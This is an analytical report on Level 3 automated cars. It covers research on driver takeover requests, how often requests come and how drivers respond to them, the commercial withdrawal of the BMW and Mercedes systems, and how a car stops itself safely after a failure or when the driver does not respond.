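The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the ones that were too difficult. The automation also does the routine work that would have kept the operator in practice.

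When a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, the driver has to handle a harder stretch of road than the one the car has just driven, and is less prepared for it than someone who had been watching the road.

The analogy has a limit, because most owners of such a car still drive by hand in towns and on country roads. Their ordinary driving skills probably fade less than those of an operator whose plant runs itself for months, but they lack practice at taking over. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In Gothenburg, however, drivers looked at the road no more during their fourth takeover than during their first.

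*Highly automated driving: the role of visuo-attentional and executive abilities in take-over success* (2025) suggests that the difficulty may lie partly in basic coordination. Drivers' hand-eye coordination helped to predict whether they took over successfully, while more complex kinds of visual attention did not. The proposed explanation is that steering depends on a continuous loop between looking and moving, and that passengers look at the road differently from drivers. If so, even someone who has watched the road throughout would need a moment before they could steer well. The researchers caution that their attention tests may capture only part of what a real takeover demands.

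This weakens one possible defence of human fallback, that drivers could glance up more often. Looking up should help them understand the scene, but it does not get them used to steering again. If drivers rarely have to take over, each takeover will be more like a first attempt than a second.

### Drivers who interrupt the stop

Some drivers respond only after the car has begun to stop itself. Burak Karakaya, an engineer at the Technical University of Munich, studied them in his dissertation, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (2024). He ran four studies:

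- In a video survey, people judged various minimal risk manoeuvres, so that he could compare what drivers want with what automated cars do.
- An experiment tested whether blocking or allowing driver interventions reduced the risk of a collision.
- Another tested a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, as an aid to deciding what to do.
- The last looked at the manoeuvre from the position of people driving nearby.

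In all four, drivers preferred different manoeuvres from the ones the cars performed. According to Karakaya, this mismatch was the main reason drivers stepped in and resolved the situation themselves.

A driver who looks up from a laptop to find the car braking in the middle lane of a motorway, with its hazard lights on, may steer into the right lane because stopping in the middle feels dangerous and the right lane appears to be free. Gold's participants made the same lane change, mostly without looking over their shoulder, but here the car is slowing down while the traffic behind it is not.

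Under the UN rules, a driver can take over while the car is slowing. Karakaya points out that SAE International's standard is more permissive at Level 4, where it lets the maker design a car that prevents the user from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

Blocking the controls stops confused drivers from making mistakes, but it relies on the car making the better choice. The car is least likely to do so when a sensor has failed or when it is in conditions it was not designed for, and these are common reasons for the manoeuvre. An alert driver who can see a lorry approaching from behind should be able to get out of its way.

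Karakaya found that some measures, such as supporting the driver's decision with information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes, can reduce the risk of a collision under certain circumstances. That seems a better starting point than a complete lock. The car could accept the driver's braking at once and resist the driver's steering only when the side sensors it needs for its own lane changes detect a vehicle in the way. This would depend on the sensors still working, so the driver would need a way to override the resistance.

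### How far to trust the experiments

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People may react more slowly in a simulator than on a motorway because nobody can get hurt. Bazilinskyy and colleagues, reviewing more recent work, report that drivers responded faster on real roads than in simulators, so the simulator studies may overstate how long drivers take to respond.

Other features of the experiments, by contrast, tend to make drivers respond faster than a commuter would after two hundred uneventful trips. In Eriksson and Stanton's study the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants had little time to become absorbed in the newspaper. The Gothenburg drivers spent four to six minutes at a time in automated mode and had practised the handover beforehand. Most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, which gives them practice. Drivers who could anticipate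 the request were about half a second faster.

These errors may partly cancel out in the average takeover time, but they mostly don't for the slowest takeovers. The volunteers are awake and know that someone is watching them. Zhang and colleagues add that some people in some experiments never responded, and that the reported averages didn't include them. The procedure therefore leaves out the drivers who matter most for a car that has to stop itself.

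Testing in real traffic does not remove the problem if the instructions are unrealistic. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested eight professional Dutch driving assessors in real traffic jams, using another Wizard of Oz car. The assessors received 88 takeover requests and took control another 43 times without a request. They kept checking the traffic while the system was on, and the researchers conclude that safe use requires active monitoring.

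But the assessors had instructions to monitor the system and to say aloud what they were thinking, so they could hardly help staying attentive. The study does show that expert drivers, left to decide for themselves, often want to intervene before the car issues a takeover request. It cannot show how they would behave after a month of reading email in the same traffic jam. An owner who watched as closely as they did would gain little from a Level 3 car.

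### Better displays, earlier warnings and driver monitoring

The simplest response to these findings is a better alert. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, drivers took over an average of 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone. The UN rules already require one or the other from the start of the request, so cars approved under them already have this benefit. Zhang and colleagues expect new kinds of alert to make takeovers only slightly faster still.

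An alert may improve drivers' understanding of the situation more than their reaction time. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) cites earlier studies in which drivers reacted faster when the alert indicated the required action, and were more aware of the situation when it included more information about the hazard. Where the message appears also matters. The drivers in Gothenburg looked away from the road because "Autopilot ending" was on the instrument display. A spoken message or a projection onto the windscreen could give the same information without drawing their eyes down.

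Staged warnings give the driver a mild alert first and an urgent one later. In the Dutch traffic jams, only four of the 54 mild requests led to an urgent one, though the drivers were attentive experts. Staged warnings address much of the problem when the system's limit is marked on the map, because the driver has time to put the laptop away and look around for 15 seconds before taking the wheel.

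Driver monitoring could also be used to adjust the warning to the driver. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), Kexin Liang's doctoral thesis at Delft, predicts takeover times and uses them to set the length of the warning. A driver using a laptop would get more time than one looking at the road.

For an unplanned event, though, the time available depends on the road situation. Knowing that a driver needs 12 seconds doesn't help if the car will reach the cones in 5.5, so the car has to act on that knowledge beforehand. It can travel more slowly while the driver is occupied, since the same 200 metres take 12 seconds at 60 km/h. It can also restrict what the driver does. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover may be urgent and suggest a mounted display instead, which the car can also switch off when it needs the driver.

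The restriction on handheld devices has the best experimental support of these measures, but it is commercially unattractive because it removes much of what buyers of an eyes-off car are paying for. Neither a mounted screen nor a lower speed will wake a sleeping driver, so the car must still be able to cope when nobody responds to its takeover request.

### What crash records can add

Records from real cars would be the best check on these findings, but there are few so far. In August 2025, Hua and colleagues found that "little is known" about how safe Level 3 systems are on the road or what part they play in collisions. By then, only Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW had put such systems on sale. The two German companies have since pulled back, so evidence from their cars will accumulate slowly. Much of the driving was also in slow, heavy traffic, where even a spotless record would be weak evidence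 about handovers at 130 km/h.

When more data arrive, the answer will depend partly on how regulators count crashes. Suppose the driver takes the wheel after four seconds, misjudges the narrowed lane and hits a barrier eight seconds later. A count of crashes with the system switched on would exclude this one, because the driver was in control at impact. Yet the crash happened before the driver's attention would normally have recovered, and well before their steering would have. To capture crashes like this, a record would have to cover at least the 40 seconds after each handover, including those in which the driver responded promptly.

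## How often can a car ask for help before people stop using it?

How often the car issues a takeover request determines how many handovers a driver faces and whether eyes-off driving is worth paying for. Researchers do not appear to have measured how frequent requests must be before people stop using such a system. The nearest evidence comes from short experiments, surveys of people who had never used one, and the sales record of two expensive German systems that worked mainly in slow traffic. Those sales suggest that early buyers got too little usable time for their money, but they do not separate the effect of interruptions from that of price.

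### What a request rate means for a commuter

The table covers only unplanned requests, for a commuter who spends one hour in eyes-off mode each working day, or about 230 hours a year. The last column assumes that requests arrive at random, which makes the chance of an hour without one e^(−r), where r is the average number per hour.

| Average rate of requests | What the commuter experiences | Chance of an uninterrupted hour |
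|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | Six each working day | 0.2% |
| One per hour | One each working day | 37% |
| One per 10 hours | Two a month | 90% |
| One per 100 hours | Two a year | 99% |
| One per 1,000 hours | One in just over four years | 99.9% |

If each interruption takes five minutes, including the manual driving and the time needed to get back to an email, a commuter who gets one request per hour loses only about 8% of that time. At one request every ten minutes, the commuter loses half.

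At one request per hour, the larger loss is that commuters cannot count on being left alone. That matters little for email but a good deal for a film or a video call, so the tolerable rate probably depends on what people bought the system for. A reasonable guess is that many would accept one request a day from a system that cost nothing extra, but few would pay several thousand euros for such a system. One request per 10 hours seems unlikely to make many people stop using it.

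Real requests also come in clusters. Roadworks on the commuter's route could cause 20 requests in four weeks, followed by more than eight months without any, and the average would still be one per 10 hours. The commuter might well stop using the system in the second week. This problem has a simple remedy in principle, because a car that has encountered the roadworks once can treat them as a planned event the next day.

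The car also makes planned requests. If the hour is split into two half-hour trips, each ending at a motorway exit, the commuter gets two of these a day, or 460 a year. People probably mind them less, since they know the exit is coming and have to drive from there anyway.

### What experiments and surveys have measured

Takeover requests come far more often in laboratory studies than a commuter would tolerate. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at TU Delft, participants travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while doing an n-back task, a memory test that involves comparing each item with one a few steps earlier. The takeover request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, seven seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead. Each participant did this nine times, once for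 every combination of three traffic densities and three versions of the task.

One request every 45 seconds is 80 an hour. Participants received all nine in about seven minutes of automated driving. A commuter who got one request every 10 hours would need more than four months to receive nine. Because the timing was random, participants couldn't predict the exact moment of a request, but they almost certainly noticed that the next one always came within a minute.

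The design is sensible for the experiment's purpose, which was to study how much warning drivers need. It doesn't show how many requests drivers will tolerate, because the participants had agreed to sit through them and could not respond to annoyance by leaving the system off long term.

Drivers in the Gothenburg road study received requests at a lower rate, four in one drive. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers looked at the road slightly more before the first request than before the other three, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it may mean that people relax once they have seen the alert work. The drivers used the system on only one day, so the effect of using it over several days remains unknown.

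Some drivers in that study looked away from the road for most of the automated driving, while others mainly watched it. The researchers connect this difference with trust, motion sickness and willingness to do something else. Tolerance of requests to take over presumably varies in a similar way. Drivers who watch the road anyway lose almost nothing when the alert sounds, but they also have little reason to buy the system.

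Surveys have reached many more people. *L3 Pilot Global User Acceptance Survey* (Kessel, 2021) reported on 27,970 drivers in 17 countries, who were surveyed online in three waves between 2019 and early 2021. Of these drivers, 57% intended to use a Level 3 car. The last wave ended in February 2021, just before Honda leased out the first such cars in Japan, so none of the respondents could have owned one. Their answers show that the idea of eyes-off driving appeals to people, but they are poor evidence of how people would react to a car that interrupted them five times in a week.

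A direct test would be to lend commuters similar cars with different request rates for several months and record how much of the available time they chose to use the system. BMW and Mercedes-Benz presumably have customer usage data that would partly answer the question, but neither company seems to have published it. Such data should also include when drivers take over without being asked, as the Dutch assessors studied by Bazilinskyy and colleagues often did, because a driver who takes over out of nervousness also has to stop reading email.

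### Requests that seem needless

People are probably more likely to tolerate a request if they can see the reason for it. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment in which a spoken assistant told drivers to take over for construction, fog, a tunnel, or rain with fog. Drivers could choose whether to comply, and the researchers counted how often they did. According to the title, drivers' behaviour showed more trust when the assistant was reliable and transparent.

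A driver in a real car is less free to ignore a request, because most people would rather take the wheel than let the car stop on a motorway. Frequent false requests may therefore be more likely to make drivers stop switching the system on than to make them ignore the requests.

As a car gets better at driving itself, a larger share of its requests for help will be needless unless engineers reduce false requests at the same rate as real ones. Suppose a car needs its driver once per 100 hours and also issues a needless request once per 100 hours. Half of its requests are then justified. If engineers improve the driving so that the car needs help only once per 1,000 hours, but the rate of false requests stays the same, ten out of every eleven requests are needless. The driver is interrupted less often but has more reason to distrust each request.

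Some justified requests will also look false. A driver who looks up because the lane markings have faded sees an ordinary road that any person could drive on. Longer warnings help people take over well, but they can look false too, since a driver given a minute's notice of roadworks looks up at a clear motorway. A short explanation, such as "roadworks in 2 km", should remove much of this problem.

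### What the first buyers got for their money

The production systems let drivers look away only in narrow conditions. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) describes BMW's terms, and BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) adds the limits on weather and roadworks. For Drive Pilot, the German figures come mainly from electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) and the American ones from Jacobs.

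| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, United States | Personal Pilot L3, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 60 km/h |
| Roads | Motorways | Certain motorways in California and Nevada | Motorways with separated carriageways |
| Conditions | Good weather and a vehicle ahead | Clear daylight | Day or night, but no rain, wintry weather below 3 °C, roadworks or toll plazas |
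| Price | €6,000–9,000 | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware | €6,000 at launch |
| Available from | May 2022 | 2023 | March 2024 |

If a system works only up to 60 km/h, the driver has to take over when a jam loosens and traffic speeds up past that limit, perhaps only until the next jam a kilometre later. The need for a vehicle ahead could have a similar effect if that vehicle turned off the road. These handovers involve no mistake by the system. They happen because the car leaves and re-enters its operational design domain within minutes.

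S&P Global (2026) attributes customers' disappointment to "limited utility and regular deactivation". This is the most direct statement linking interruptions to the commercial failure, although "regular" could mean once an hour or once every few minutes. In June 2025 Mercedes-Benz's American arm, MBUSA (2025), told dealers to install new software that made Drive Pilot available more often, including in certain construction zones.

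The limits also raise the price of each usable hour. An American subscriber who could use Drive Pilot for an hour every working day would pay about $11 an hour, excluding the hardware. If only ten minutes of each day's commute met the conditions, the same subscription would cost $65 an hour. In Europe, Fortune (2024) put the package at €5,000 to €7,000 for three years, which comes to €7 to €10 an hour for someone who uses it an hour a day and €43 to €61 for someone who uses it ten minutes a day. Many people would pay the lower prices to get an hour of work done, but at the higher prices a taxi may seem a reasonable alternative.

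BMW also sold a Level 2 motorway assistant that let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they kept watching the road. In March 2026 BMWBLOG reported that the newest version of BMW's Level 2 assistance, in the iX3, cost €1,450, against €5,110 for Personal Pilot L3. Buyers could have continuous help while watching the road, or pay about three and a half times as much to look away occasionally. Most evidently preferred the continuous help, but the price difference makes their choice much weaker evidence of how people value uninterrupted use than it would have been at equal prices.

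### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew their systems

BMW gave a commercial explanation. Joachim Post, its head of development, said in March 2026 that "the demand for this was not at a stage where we could be profitable". He has also said that not every customer will pay for the additional sensors and safety equipment, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. BMW offered the system from 2024 to mid-2026, according to its own overview. The company says any future version must be safe, useful to customers and economically viable.

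Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes-Benz gave similar reasons for leaving Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class: lukewarm demand and high production costs. Jörg Burzer, its chief technology officer, later conceded that the system had come too early. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* quotes him as saying, "You have to work on what the customer really wants."

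Mercedes-Benz also faced two technical obstacles. The computer behind Drive Pilot had reached its limit at 95 km/h, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, so a software update could not widen the system's use. Jacobs reports that Mercedes-Benz ended its contract with its lidar supplier, Luminar, in 2025 because Luminar had not met the terms, and that Luminar later declared bankruptcy.

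These causes are hard to rank. A wider speed range would have made the system more useful and might have attracted enough buyers to spread the cost, but it needed a new computer, which would have been hard to justify with so few buyers. Irritation with takeover requests may have contributed to the weak demand, but it cannot explain why people who looked at the price and the map of approved roads never bought the system, and these people must be the great majority.

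The companies did not cite safety as a reason for the withdrawals. This is consistent with the systems having worked as intended, but companies rarely volunteer a safety problem as the reason for dropping a product. The withdrawals are evidence about whether people would pay for eyes-off driving in a traffic jam, but they provide almost none about whether it was dangerous.

Part of the cost comes from safety requirements. Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes and power supply and some duplicate sensors, so that after a single fault the car can still steer and slow down until the driver responds. According to WardsAuto, the Level 2 system that Mercedes-Benz now favours lacks this full fail-operational design because its driver is supposed to be watching already. Buyers of an eyes-off car pay for all of this equipment even if they can use the system for only ten minutes a day.

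### Wider limits and fewer requests

Reports conflict on whether Mercedes-Benz has given up on Level 3. Motor1 reports that the company intends to go straight to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. The Czech account of Drive Pilot is more persuasive because it draws on several company statements from 2026. These describe a new version that would work at up to 130 km/h, more often and in more kinds of weather. Georges Massing, who leads the development of driver assistance, said in June that the company was not abandoning Level 3. Chief executive Ola Källenius expects it to return in two to three years, auto motor und sport reported, but the company has not named a date.

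In February 2025, Stellantis announced that its AutoDrive technology, which included eyes-off driving in certain conditions, was ready for use. It then shelved the Level 3 project before selling the system because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand, according to Sina Auto's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). Because no customer ever used the system, we can't tell from this decision how buyers would have behaved, only what the company expected of them.

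Honda was first to market in 2021, with an eyes-off system for congested expressways in its Legend saloon. It leased out only 100 of the cars, enough to demonstrate the technology but far too few to test demand. Honda is now planning another eyes-off system, and Ford and General Motors both aim to launch theirs in 2028. General Motors intends to start with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large luxury car, while Ford has chosen its new platform for cheaper electric vehicles.

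These plans should provide a better test than the German systems did, especially if Ford can keep the price down. A car that stays in eyes-off mode at normal motorway speed does not have to hand back control each time a jam clears. If such cars also sell poorly, price and the restriction to traffic jams will be less convincing explanations, and the requests to take over will be a more likely one.

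### What rare requests do to readiness

Carmakers have good commercial reasons to reduce requests as far as they can, but a driver who almost never gets one has no practice in responding. We can estimate how much practice the commuter with 230 eyes-off hours a year would get by keeping a car for three years.

| | One request per 10 hours | One request per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unplanned requests in three years | 69 | 0.7 |
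| Share of owners who never get one | Practically none | 50% |
| Share of all requests that are the driver's first | 1.4% | 72% |

At the lower rate, nearly three-quarters of unplanned requests go to a driver who has never had one in that car. Most of these drivers never have another takeover, and people in the experiments were about one second faster on their second.

Rare requests probably do less harm to a driver's ability to notice the alarm than to their memory of what it means and what to look at before taking the wheel. A loud alarm and a jolt of the brakes will attract attention even if the last one came four years ago.

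Some experimental evidence suggests that drivers take over better when they expect to. Merat and colleagues found that people regained control better when the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had not been watching the road. Inattention may therefore explain some of the difference, but the result agrees with the half-second advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for drivers who could anticipate a request.

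Handovers at motorway exits will keep drivers familiar with the controls, but they may also teach drivers that an alert means an exit is approaching and there is no hurry. With two planned requests per hour and one unplanned request per 1,000 hours, the commuter gets 2,000 unhurried requests for every one that may be urgent. A distinct sound for urgent requests would help, though drivers who have never heard it would still have to work out what it meant.

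Airline pilots face a similar problem with engine failures and rehearse them regularly in a simulator. A car could run drills on an empty stretch of road. Monthly five-minute drills would take about three hours over three years, less than half a percent of the commuter's eyes-off time. But the driver would then get about 50 drills for each real unplanned request, and might reasonably treat the real one as another drill. Announcing the drills in advance would avoid that confusion, but it would also remove the surprise that makes a real request difficult.

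The exits may offer a better opportunity, because the driver has to take over there anyway. A car with a driver-facing camera could check whether the driver looked at the road and the mirrors before taking the wheel, and show a reminder afterwards if not. Repetition without such feedback seems unlikely to be enough, since it did not noticeably improve the Gothenburg drivers' attention to the road.

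## How does a car pull over without a driver?

If the driver sleeps through the takeover request, the car has to find a place to stop and get there by itself, possibly with damaged equipment or in conditions its maker did not design it for. The whole manoeuvre has eight steps:

1. Detect that the trip cannot continue as planned.
2. Establish which sensors, computers, brakes, steering and power supplies still work.
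3. List the stopping places that the car can reach with what is left.
4. Compare the risk of driving to each place and of standing there.
5. Drive to the best one, and revise the choice if the traffic or the car's condition changes.
6. Stop.
7. Hold the car still, even if the power fails.
8. Signal to other traffic and call for help.

For the car with the sleeping driver, the second step is easy because everything on the car works. If its side sensors had failed, it could not safely cross a lane and would have to rule out a shoulder on the far side of one. A mistake in the first two steps can make the later steps harmful, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

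### Straight, in-lane and shoulder stops

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the international standard for this manoeuvre, ISO 23793. The standard's first part, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), applies to cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. It separates stops on the road shoulder from two types of stop in a traffic lane. The table's entries on sensing and control describe what each stop involves in practice and are not the standard's wording.

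| | Straight stop (type 1) | In-lane stop (type 2) | Road-shoulder stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Brakes without following the lane | Brakes while steering along its lane | Leaves the lane and stops beside it |
| Sensing | Objects ahead | Objects ahead and the lane's edges | The same, plus the shoulder and traffic beside and behind |
| Control | Brakes, and enough stability not to swerve | Brakes and steering | Brakes, steering and usually drive power |
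| Detailed requirements | Part 1, published July 2024 | Part 1, published July 2024 | Part 2, a draft in August 2026 |

Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that Part 2, still a draft, will set minimum requirements and test procedures for the shoulder stop. Two years after ISO published a test for stopping in traffic, carmakers therefore still had only a draft test for pulling onto the shoulder.

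According to ISO, the manoeuvre should stop the car "in the safest achievable way", which is not necessarily the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to do this, for example by stopping in a live lane. Its collision avoidance keeps working separately throughout.

Once the manoeuvre has started, the system may not return to normal driving by itself. According to Kröger and Brettin, the standard always requires some human interaction before the car resumes its trip. This should prevent a car with an intermittent sensor fault from repeatedly stopping and setting off again, but every false alarm also leaves the car stopped until someone intervenes.

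The standard is inconsistent about what to call the car's response to a sleeping driver. Its introduction lists a driver's failure to take over among the events that lead to a minimal risk manoeuvre. But ISO also adopts SAE International's definition of a failure mitigation strategy, which covers a driver who fails to respond for a long time. A maker could cite the standard for either term.

### Matching the stop to the cause

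ISO does not specify how a car should detect a failure and decide to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the causes. Kröger and Brettin have since listed nearly 30 causes and sorted them into three groups. The first contains faults and disturbances within the operational design domain, such as a software error, a lost radio connection or flash ice. The second covers the limits of the domain, including a driver who does not take over when the car leaves it. The third covers events the designers did not consider or thought too unlikely to plan for.

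Knowing the cause helps the car work out what it can still do. Flash ice leaves all its equipment working but might limit braking to about 1 m/s², so stopping from 60 km/h takes 139 metres instead of the 35 needed at 4 m/s². With a broken axle, the road is fine but the car may be unable to steer to the shoulder.

Japanese researchers Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues (2022), in *Classification of Minimal Risk Maneuver for Automated Driving*, classified the triggering conditions and the appropriate manoeuvre for each. The conditions include a driver not responding to a request to take over at Level 3 or below, and a Level 4 vehicle being about to leave its operational design domain.

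In a follow-up, *Decision Strategy for Stop Method in MRM based on Operational Design Domain*, Yoshino, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023) showed that the right stopping place and method for a trigger depend on the domain the system is designed for, so no single classification suits every car. For example, a system confined to motorways with a continuous shoulder can plan to stop on the shoulder almost anywhere, while a system that also works in long tunnels needs an alternative.

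Pulling over automatically is also useful in cars that people drive themselves. The Japanese transport ministry's *ドライバー異常時対応システム 発展型（路肩等退避型） 一般道路版 基本設計書* (MLIT, 2019) sets out a basic design for a system that moves the car to the shoulder or a similar place on ordinary roads when the driver has an emergency.

No classification can list a manoeuvre for an event nobody foresaw, so the car needs a default that it can perform without knowing what went wrong. The obvious candidate is a controlled stop in its own lane, provided enough of the car still works to make the stop.

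### What the car can still do after a failure

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, distinguishes mainly between parking outside the lane and stopping in the car's path. To leave the lane and park, a car needs steering, braking, propulsion and the ability to detect and respond to objects. If it lacks any of these, or if traffic or an obstruction prevents it from parking, it should make a controlled stop in its path. With enough duplicate equipment, it may be able to finish the trip, perhaps at a lower speed.

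Engineers describe these outcomes with three terms, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte et al., 2021) defines more precisely. A fail-operational system still performs normally after a fault, and a fail-degraded one performs less well but remains safe. A fail-safe system stops performing its normal function and moves to a defined safe condition. Each term applies only to particular faults, so a claim that a car has "fail-operational brakes" is of little use unless the maker names the failures they can survive.

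A car that must reach the shoulder after any single failure needs a second channel for braking, steering, power and computing. *Functional Safety Concept of "Minimum Risk Maneuver" in Conditional Driving Automation* (Balakrishnan, 2022) proposes redundant and fail-operational systems for Level 3 cars because the driver may not respond. The table shows what a car with such equipment could probably do after various failures.

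| What has failed | What the car can probably still do |
|---|---|
| One of several overlapping sensors | Reach the shoulder slowly, if the others cover the traffic it has to cross |
| The main computer | Reach the shoulder using a second computer |
| The main steering motor | Reach the shoulder using a second motor, or brake in a straight line if there is none |
| The main brake channel | Slow down with the second channel, perhaps less strongly |
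| The main power supply | Reach the shoulder if the reserve lasts long enough |
| The main and reserve power supplies | Brake only, with a device that needs no electricity |
| An axle or the steering linkage | Stop in its path |

A car running on reserve power has limited time to pull over. If the reserve lasts two minutes, the car can travel 2 km at 60 km/h, but only 167 metres in a jam moving at 5 km/h. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium cites slow, heavy traffic as an example of when the car may exhaust its reserve before it reaches the side of the road. The car should therefore keep enough power to brake to a stop, even if that means stopping before it reaches the shoulder.

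A second channel helps little if the same event disables both. The consortium's examples include a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once and a cyberattack with no known countermeasure. It also describes redundant sensors that report conflicting information, so that the car may be unable to tell which is right. Two different kinds of sensor in different places should protect better against such events than two identical cameras behind the same dirty windscreen.

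### A separate system for stopping

If a car's main system can no longer recognise its surroundings or plan a path, the brakes and steering need instructions from another source, even if they still work. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, built and tested such a source for UNICARagil, a German research project on driverless vehicles.

While the main system is working, it plans an emergency path and sets a maximum speed for each point on the path. If the main system fails, Safe Halt steers the car along this path to the stopping place. Safe Halt checks the way ahead with its own radar and ultrasonic sensors and slows down for obstacles. It may not exceed the planned maximum speeds.

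Ackermann says Safe Halt differs from the other stopping systems he reviews mainly in its modular design, but also in its separate sensors. One of those other systems, by Magdici and Althoff, plans an emergency path that avoids every position other road users could reach. This works for a short stop, but a longer drive to a better place is riskier because the car receives no new information on the way. The danger grows quickly on a motorway, where a car travelling 36 km/h faster than the one in front closes a gap of 100 metres in ten seconds.

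Another design in the review, by vom Dorff and colleagues, has two path planners. The main planner only has to stop sending paths when it fails, so it may use neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to guarantee. The second planner has to keep working after a fault. This division seems sensible because the maker can keep the function that stops the car simple and still use a more capable system for ordinary driving. The design does depend on the car detecting that the main planner is wrong, since a faulty planner may keep sending bad paths.

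Safe Halt passed tests in simulation, on its hardware and in prototype vehicles, and Ackermann concludes that it can handle a large share of the possible combinations of faults. But it needs working brakes, steering and motion control, so it cannot handle a complete electrical failure. He recommends validating it in public traffic. He considered only Levels 4 and 5.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn et al., 2024) describes a hydraulic and mechanical device for stopping a car after a complete electrical failure. While the car is working, a computer repeatedly updates the device's settings to suit the surrounding traffic. If the power fails, the device carries out the stop using its last settings, without electricity. Its braking suits the traffic just before the failure, but it cannot respond to anything that happens afterwards.

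A simpler option is brakes that engage automatically when they lose power. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) treats these as one way to stop the car. Such brakes are easier to build and check than a planner, but a fixed braking force that suits a dry, empty road could cause a skid on a wet one or a rear-end collision in heavy traffic.

Experts disagree about whether the definition should include a separate stopping system. ISO treats the manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system, whereas Brettin and colleagues want a dedicated system for it, at least in cars that remote staff may drive. The dispute is partly about labels, since a maker could call its backup part of the automated system. The practical question is which faults can disable both normal driving and the stop. There are fewer such faults if the backup has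 its own sensors and computer.

### Why a blind stop barely counts

A car that has lost all its sensors can still brake, but it cannot detect whether braking is safe, so Brettin and colleagues do not accept such a stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre. The straight stop in ISO 23793 does not have to be made without sensors, because the standard includes requirements for detection as well as braking, and a car can monitor the road ahead even when it cannot steer.

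In an earlier study, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road, with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. Brettin and colleagues report that the straight-line stop was unsafe under the study's assumptions. They also cite BSI Flex 1886, a British standard on remote operation, which describes stopping in a straight line as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

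A car that brakes without steering can also leave its lane on a motorway curve. Suppose it enters a curve with a radius of 1 km at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² with its wheels pointing straight ahead. It starts to leave its lane after little more than a second and stops after 163 metres, about 13 metres to the side of the path it should have followed, which is more than three lane widths.

Even a slow vehicle can be dangerous. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examines a driverless vehicle that moves slowly along the hard shoulder. Its emergency mode, Safe Halt, does not use sensors to observe the surroundings. If the vehicle fails to stop in this mode, it could drift into the right-hand lane, in the path of a convoy of lorries.

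A mathematical proof of the safety design does not establish that the car will stop safely either. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a car that can make a detour, a comfortable stop or an emergency stop, depending on which parts have failed. After several faults in succession, the car's last option is to brake blindly as hard as possible. The proof assumes that the car is safe as soon as it enters this mode. Although it may show that the car starts braking after those faults, it cannot show that the driver behind will stop in time.

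Blind braking is still better than letting the car roll on without control. But it is failure mitigation, and a maker should not count it as evidence that the car can reach a minimal risk condition.

### Stop in the lane or drive 800 metres?

Researchers have disagreed about how far a damaged car should go to find a better place to stop. According to Ackermann's summary, Hörwick argued in a 2011 study of driver assistance that changing lanes was too complex and that the car should stop gently in its own lane. Four years later, Reschka and Maurer argued that on fast roads the car should leave the flow of traffic. They added that it must not block emergency vehicles and must be visible to other drivers from far enough away.

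Better sensors and planning have weakened Hörwick's objection, but it still applies to a car that has lost the sensors it needs. Leonhardt, also cited in Ackermann's review, suggests considering the risk of driving to a stopping place as well as the risk of stopping there. Ackermann found that existing methods compared these risks poorly and that common measures of risk were lacking.

An example with invented figures shows how the comparison works. A car is in the lane nearest the edge of a motorway that has no continuous shoulder. One of its forward sensors has failed and it has slowed to 60 km/h. There is an emergency refuge 800 metres ahead on the same side, 48 seconds away. Help will take 20 minutes to arrive. The assumed chances of a serious crash are:

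- 50 in a million for each kilometre driven with the failed sensor
- 10 in a million for each minute standing in the lane
- 0.5 in a million for each minute standing in the refuge

| Serious crashes per million cases (invented) | Stop in the lane now | Drive 800 m to the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| On the way | 0 | 40 |
| While standing for 20 minutes | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 50 |

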